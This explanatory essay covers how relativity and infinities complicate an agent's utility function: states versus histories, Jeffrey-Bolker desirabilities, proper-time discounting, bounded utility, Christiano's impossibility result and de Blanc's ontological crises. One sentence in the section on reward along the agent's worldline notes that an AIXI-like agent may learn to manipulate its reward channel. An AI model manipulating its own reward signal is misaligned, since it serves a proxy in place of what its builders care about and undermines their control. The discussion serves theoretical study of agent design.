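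They also ask how a single state could be compatible with the richness of our experience. They answer that an observer with S degrees of freedom can describe the universe with a theory that has about e^S independent states, or about 10⁴³ for S = 100. The method treats the observer as approximately classical, like a cat that is either alive or dead and never a mixture of the two. *The gravitational path integral from an observer's point of view* (2025) proposes a similar rule, which Engelhardt and colleagues describe as the limiting case for an observer with infinitely many degrees of freedom.

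Engelhardt and colleagues apply the first rule to every observer and find that the laws then give different answers for different observers. In one of their examples, a closed universe shares quantum correlations with two other universes but is not connected to them through space. The closed universe exists for an observer inside it but not for an observer in one of the other universes.

The physicists do not extend this to value either. If the closed universe contained a million happy people, its inhabitants would include them in the total and outsiders would not. Changing coordinates could not settle the disagreement, because it is about who exists. However, Engelhardt and colleagues found that observers agree, apart from tiny errors, whenever they can communicate. An agent who compares only the effects of their own acts could therefore ignore the problem, but it would remain for someone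 who wants a total for everything that exists.

Physicists have not settled what role observers play. In *Observers seeing gravitational Hilbert spaces*, Chen (2025) develops a common framework for the competing rules. According to *The Observer Paradigm in Semiclassical Gravity* (2026), the proposals mostly lead to the same mathematics but leave open what kind of thing an observer is. Giddings expects observers to be ordinary quantum systems within the universe and doubts that idealised observers belong in the fundamental theory.

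The question could matter for our own universe. *Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers* (2026) points out that space is closed in the simplest solution of Einstein's equations with a positive cosmological constant, the standard form of dark energy. In the paper's model, the presence of an "observer" guarantees that a closed universe has more than one possible state. A utility function could then distinguish better histories of such a universe from worse ones, but only in a description that includes the observer.

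## What an agent's utility function should range over

Anyone who designs an agent has to decide what its utility function assigns numbers to. It could be states of the world at one moment, whole histories, or propositions about the world. In 2021, two readers of the LessWrong post *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments* disagreed about whether relativity counts against using states.

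### States of the world

A state is a complete description of the world at one time. Many models of decision-making have the world move from one state to the next in discrete steps. One of the two readers argued that these models contain an accidental assumption about time. Observers in relative motion divide spacetime into moments differently, so an agent that can only think in states is needlessly limited, and capable agents would not all come to think that way.

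The other reader considered this a category mistake, because agents think at a much higher level of abstraction than fundamental physics, and if they think in states, a theory of their goals should too. Human intuitions ignore relativity, yet people can reason about it when a problem requires it. The reader who objected to states conceded that the objection is usually pedantic, and would press it only if an important conclusion about rational agents depended on states. A third reader said that no realistic agent can represent the world in that much detail.

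Who is right depends on the distance between the things the goal concerns. Suppose an agent must make sure that at least one of two beacons, 4 light-years apart, is lit at every moment. For an observer at rest relative to the beacons, the first is dark throughout January and the second for a month from late May, so one is always lit. For an observer flying from the first towards the second at a tenth of the speed of light, the second outage comes about five months earlier relative to the first, and both beacons are dark at once, so the goal does not determine whether the agent has failed. If the beacons were on opposite sides of the Earth, the shift for the same observer would be only about four thousandths of a second.

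*Against Time in Agent Models*, another LessWrong post, recommends modelling agents with an alternative to states that programmers already use. It replaces the timeline with a network in which arrows run from each event to the events it affects. A single timeline can misrepresent events that have no fixed order. Suppose one computer performs step A and then step B, while another performs step C, and nothing determines whether C comes before, between or after the other two. The best way to show on a timeline that C has no fixed order relative to A is to put them at the same time, and the same goes for C and B. But then A and B would also be at the same time, although B comes after A.

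One reader of that post noted that relativity orders events in the same way, with each computer on its own worldline. All observers agree on which events can influence which, so an agent with such a model doesn't need a universal "now". Another reader pointed out that the method fails if spacetime contains loops in time.

### Whole histories

A utility function over whole histories does not need a "now" either. The defender of utility functions over states had already raised the main objection to it: every possible behaviour maximises some function of this kind. Whatever an agent does, it maximises the function that assigns 1 to every history in which it does exactly that and 0 to all others, so even a machine that twitches at random counts as a perfect maximiser.

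The critic replied that the idea regains content if we assume the utility function is simple. When people have time to think in an unfamiliar situation, simple goals and beliefs may predict their actions better than simple habits do. But the critic was unsure what argument would show that highly capable agents have simple utility functions.

The critic also suggested a simple form for such functions, a weighted sum of local value. One slides a small window over the history, scores what is visible at each position and adds up the scores. A window one time step long gives the reward functions that engineers use to train agents, and a longer one can score a change over several steps. Utilitarianism results from sliding a person-sized window over all of spacetime and scoring zero wherever there is no person.

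The other reader thought that rewards could express utilitarianism too, if the reward at each time step were the net happiness at that step. But this adds up happiness across distant places at one moment, which again requires a universal "now". The person-sized window avoids this problem, but it does not guarantee a finite sum, because an infinite universe has infinitely many people to score.

### Expectations for propositions

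In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski questions whether an agent has to evaluate complete worlds at all. He criticises the view that rational preferences come from a computable function that takes a full physical description of the universe and returns a number. His alternative draws on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who gave each proposition a probability P and a desirability V. If A and B cannot both be true, the numbers must satisfy

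V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

For example, suppose a colony has a 25 per cent chance of thriving, with desirability 80, and a 75 per cent chance of failing, with desirability 0. Founding the colony then has desirability 20. The theory does not require complete worlds, which would be propositions that settle every question. Bolker and Jeffrey's axioms even assume that every proposition can be made more specific, which rules out complete worlds. The agent never has to evaluate the universe as a whole or sum utility over points of spacetime.

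Demski illustrates the advantage with a button that an agent may press on any day it likes. Pressing it is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. No computer program can calculate this utility from a day-by-day record of history, because no finite number of days proves that the agent will never press the button. But the agent can still calculate an expected utility. Suppose it starts with a probability of ½ that it will never press the button, ¼ that it will press it on the first day, ⅛ on the second, and so on. The expected utility is 0 at the start, −3.3 after one day without a press and −6 after two. The agent can see that it should press the button now, without examining an infinite future.

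An agent in an infinite universe could likewise prefer "the child recovers" to "the child does not recover" without assigning the universe a total. However, the axioms only require the numbers to be consistent with one another, whatever their source. An agent that derived them from the total happiness in the universe would again have to evaluate ∞ − ∞. Some propositions, such as "most people in Andromeda are happy now", also depend on a choice of observer.

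A reviewer of Demski's essay considered the framework only a hint of a solution. A full theory would have to specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how observations change their desirability. The reviewer also thought utility functions could be kept, and pointed to infra-Bayesian physicalism, which replaces ordinary expected values with a more general kind but has its own restrictive condition.

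### What the theorems about expected utility require

The usual argument for utility functions rests on representation theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's ranking of lotteries satisfies a few axioms, such as transitivity, it matches the ranking by expected utility for some utility function. Leonard Savage's theorem also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* says that Savage and Jeffrey both treated preferences between acts with uncertain outcomes as the fundamental concept. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that none of these theorems concerns whether others can exploit an agent that violates the axioms.

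None of the axioms requires utility to be a sum over places either. Suppose one agent values two planets with happiness a and b at a + b, and another values them at ab. Both agents can satisfy every axiom and still choose differently. Suppose they can either give each planet 4 units of happiness or toss a coin to decide which planet gets 10 and which gets nothing. The first agent tosses the coin, because 10 is more than 8, while the second prefers the equal split, because 16 is more than 0.

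Additivity comes from further assumptions about how a group's good depends on its members. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that if each person's preferences and society's preferences all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society follows the Pareto principle, then society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Utilitarianism with and without Expected Utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) proves related results, including one for populations of varying size. If individual welfare satisfies expected utility theory, its conditions require society to rank prospects by expected total utility. Someone who rejects these conditions can maximise expected utility without adding anything up across people. Harsanyi's theorem also does not define the sum when there are infinitely many people.

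Agents that assign infinite values to outcomes have to give up von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. Under this axiom, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. But if A is infinitely good, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, any lottery with a positive chance of A is better than B. *Evaluating the Infinite* suggests either dropping the axiom or allowing infinitesimal probabilities.

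### Reward along the agent's own worldline

Designers who want to avoid infinite values can change the agent's goal. *Infinities In Ethics*, a short overview by steven0461, sorts Bostrom's list of possible solutions into three groups, which change the values an agent counts, how it combines them, or how it acts on the result, for instance by ignoring very small probabilities.

One way to limit what counts is to give the agent a reward r that depends only on what happens to it, and to discount by its own clock:

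U = ∫ r(τ) e^{−δτ} dτ.

All observers agree on τ, and the integral is finite if r is bounded. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a steady reward of 1 per year is worth 100 even if it continues forever. An agent's goal need not be impartial, so it can discount by the agent's own clock, even though such discounting fails as an impartial ranking of outcomes.

An agent that discounts rewards by its own elapsed time runs into problems when it has more than one successor. Suppose it discounts at a continuous rate of 1% per year and makes a copy of itself, and one of the two stays at home while the other travels. When they meet again, 10 years have passed for the first and 6 for the second. A reward at the reunion is weighted by e^{−0.1} ≈ 0.905 for the one who stayed and e^{−0.06} ≈ 0.942 for the traveller. If each could have 0.92 at departure or 1 at the reunion, the one who stays would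 take the reward at once and the traveller would wait, even though they started with the same goal and agree on all the facts. The original agent also has to decide how to count two successors. If it adds up their rewards, it can double its score by making another copy of each.

The rule also gives an agent a reason to travel fast. A reward that will be available on Earth in 500 years has a weight of about 0.007 for an agent that waits at home. If the agent spends those centuries on a ship where only five years pass, the weight is about 0.95. The trip makes the reward about 140 times as valuable to the agent without changing the reward.

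A more basic objection is that people usually want an agent to change the world, not just its own experiences. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) discusses AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the values it receives through a reward channel. This goal still applies after any change in the agent's theory of physics, because its possible observations stay the same. But de Blanc points out that the reward signal is only a proxy for what the agent's builders care about, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. An agent that cares about strangers it will never hear from needs a goal that covers events outside its own worldline.

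### Restricting what counts

An agent could count everything that happens in its causal future, no matter who experiences it. All observers agree on which events those are. If the goal is additive, leaving out all other events doesn't change how the agent ranks its options, because it can't affect those events. The causal future shrinks as time passes, but the agent can no longer affect the events that drop out, so its ranking of the remaining options stays the same.

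If an agent's goal is not additive, its ranking of options can change when people drop out of its causal future. Suppose the agent wants a high average level of well-being in its causal future and plans a colony that would raise the average slightly. If many unhappy people then drop out, the average among the rest rises, and the colony may now lower it. The agent would then cancel the plan, although the colony itself had not changed.

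The restriction doesn't guarantee a finite total either, because with constant dark energy the volume of the whole future light cone is infinite. A reader of *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a LessWrong post about a related problem, suggested multiplying the maximum density of information by the volume of one's future light cone up to the heat death of the universe. Only finitely many different outcomes would fit into that volume, but that is because the calculation stops at the heat death.

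A fixed, finite region gives a finite total. For example, the agent could use a double light cone, counting everything that a signal sent from Earth today could reach and return from within 1,000 years. But the edges of this region distort the agent's choices. Earth counts for the full 1,000 years, while a colony 300 light-years away counts only from year 300 to year 700, so the agent has a reason to move happy people closer to Earth and unhappy people further away.

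The end of the period has a similar effect. Suppose planting an orchard uses 30 units, and the orchard produces 1 unit a year after its first 20 years. Planting it in year 0 gives 980 units before the period ends, but planting it in year 960 gives only 20, so the agent would not plant it then. In the final year, the agent would cut down a healthy orchard if the firewood were worth 2 units.

Keeping the horizon 100 years ahead removes the final year but makes the agent's preferences conflict with those of its later self. Suppose a disaster worth −1,000 will occur in 100 years and six months unless the agent gives up 50 units next year to prevent it. Today the disaster lies beyond the horizon but the loss of 50 units does not, so the agent would give up as much as 50 units to stop its later self from acting. Next year the disaster will be within the horizon, and the agent will want to prevent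 it.

### Bounded utility

Even if every possible universe has a finite total, the expected total may be infinite. Suppose the number of happy people is 2 billion with probability ½, 4 billion with probability ¼, 8 billion with probability ⅛, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 billion to the expected number, so the sum never stops growing. This is the eighteenth-century St Petersburg gamble. Paul Christiano thinks his actual uncertainty about the number of happy people is like this.

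In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Christiano proves that the difficulty does not depend on calculating expected values. Let O be some starting outcome, and let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be a series of ever better prizes. Each prize is more than twice as good as the one before, in the sense that a coin toss between O and the next prize is better than the present prize for certain. A toss between O and A₁ is also better than O. Now consider the lottery

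L = ½ O + ¼ A₁ + ⅛ A₂ + (1/16) A₃ + …

where each fraction is the probability of the outcome next to it. Replace O with a toss between O and A₁, replace A₁ with a toss between O and A₂, and so on. Every replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery should be better than L. But its chance of O is half of the total, or ½, its chance of A₁ is half of ½, or ¼, and its chance of A₂ is half of ¼, or ⅛. The new lottery is L itself, so L would be better than L.

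The proof assumes that improving every possible result of a lottery improves the lottery, even when there are infinitely many results. It doesn't assume a utility function or transitivity. Giving up the lottery principle can make an agent indifferent to receiving an extra dollar in every possible world, which Christiano finds unsatisfying.

Several readers would restrict the probabilities instead. If populations of 2, 4, 8, … billion had probabilities of 3/4, 3/16, 3/64, …, the expected population would be 3 billion, although there is no largest possible population. Christiano replies that the probabilities we actually assign to larger populations do not seem to fall this fast. Another reader suggested that an agent cannot restrict its probabilities this way if it gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program can describe, with more weight on shorter programs. For any unbounded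 utility function that a program can compute, another program of fixed length can describe a St Petersburg gamble.

A utility function with an upper and a lower bound avoids the problem, since its expected value is always finite. For instance, one could value x billion happy lives at

u = x/(x + 10)

which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Ord objects in *Evaluating the Infinite* that bounding utility changes our values even in finite cases, since an extra happy life can no longer have the same value however many others there are. With this function, adding a billion lives to 10 billion raises u by about 0.024, while adding a billion to 990 billion raises it by about 0.00001, or roughly 2,400 times less. A certainty of 90 billion lives scores 0.9 and is better than an even chance of a trillion or none, which scores about 0.5. Someone who cares equally about every life would choose the gamble.

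Ord's method assigns the St Petersburg gamble an infinite number, but that number depends on how one adds. Adding by prize size gives about log₂ ω, while adding by the number of coin tosses gives ω, which is infinitely larger.

Christiano considers bounding utility by far the easiest solution, but doubts that people can choose it, because whether someone's preferences are bounded is a fact about that person. In a comment, he quotes someone who loves life "without limit or upper bound". One reader objected that such statements may not describe how people actually make decisions.

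Bounding the utility function does not help when the sum within a single universe is infinite or undefined. If every available outcome contains infinitely many happy lives and no bad ones, u is 1 whatever the agent does, so rescuing a child makes no difference. If the outcomes also contain infinitely many bad lives, x is undefined and the formula cannot be applied. Even in a finite universe, a bounded utility function would make the value of a rescue on Earth depend on how many people are happy in distant galaxies, as average utilitarianism does.

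### When the agent's model of time changes

An agent may receive a goal before it learns that its picture of the world is wrong. De Blanc calls the result an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists. In one of his examples, an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not fundamental, it may not know how to apply the goal.

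De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one, with probabilities where the match is uncertain, and then using the old utility function. If φ(s′|s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state s′, the new utility is

U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′|s) U_old(s′).

The translation should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are nearly the same, it should match their states almost one to one. De Blanc's program looks for translations in both directions and adjusts them until each model can predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible.

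He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. Ten runs of the search reached several different solutions. The best one matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, so the agent should still go to the right-hand end. It matched the new middle position to each of the two old inner positions with a probability of about one half. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the middle position would now have a utility of about 0.5.

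Suppose an agent's goal is to add up happiness over all moments of universal time, and it learns that no such moments exist. In its old model, counting the happy people at each moment gave the same total as adding up the happy years in each life. In the new model, possible translations of the goal can give different totals, as they do for the twins who age 10 and 6 years while apart, each enjoying one unit of happiness per year by their own clock.

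| Translation of the old goal | Total for the twins | What the agent has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Count happy people at each moment, by the home twin's time | 20 | A state of rest |
| Count happy people at each moment, by the outbound observer's time | 33.3 | A state of rest |
| Count happy people at each moment of cosmic time, if home moves with the expansion | 20 | A way to smooth out matter |
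| Add up each person's happiness by that person's own clock | 16 | Whether clock time or felt time matters |
| Add up only the agent's own happiness, by its own clock | 10 or 6 | Which twin it is |

The agent would not learn from its experience on Earth which translation to use. Two people whose speeds differ by 30 kilometres per second, the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, disagree by only about 13 seconds on the length of an 80-year life. The first four translations therefore give almost the same totals for everyone who has ever lived, and diverge only for fast ships, strong gravity or distant events.

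De Blanc's requirements rule out some of the options. Flat, empty spacetime has no preferred state of rest, so a translation that depends only on structure cannot select one. It also cannot treat all states of rest equally, for the same reason that an average over all reference frames cannot. But if the new model includes the matter in our universe, cosmic time is part of its structure, so the translation can use it. Adding up happiness by each person's own clock works in both cases and needs no "now", so it is the most natural translation for this goal, although not the only one.

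For other goals, no one choice stands out. An agent that discounted happiness by universal date could switch to cosmic time, its own clock or the age of each person, and each choice would weight the same events differently. The agent with the two beacons could require at least one to be lit at every moment of cosmic time, or at every moment for every observer. The stricter requirement would forbid the second beacon from being dark within four years of any outage of the first, because some observer would find the two outages simultaneous.

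De Blanc leaves open how to extend his method to continuous models and to time steps of different lengths, and relativity would require both. He also suggests that programmers could specify a utility function in a model they understand and have a computer translate it into many other possible models before they switch the agent on. The programmers themselves would then have to choose between translations like those in the table, because the agent could not work out which one they had meant by learning more physics.
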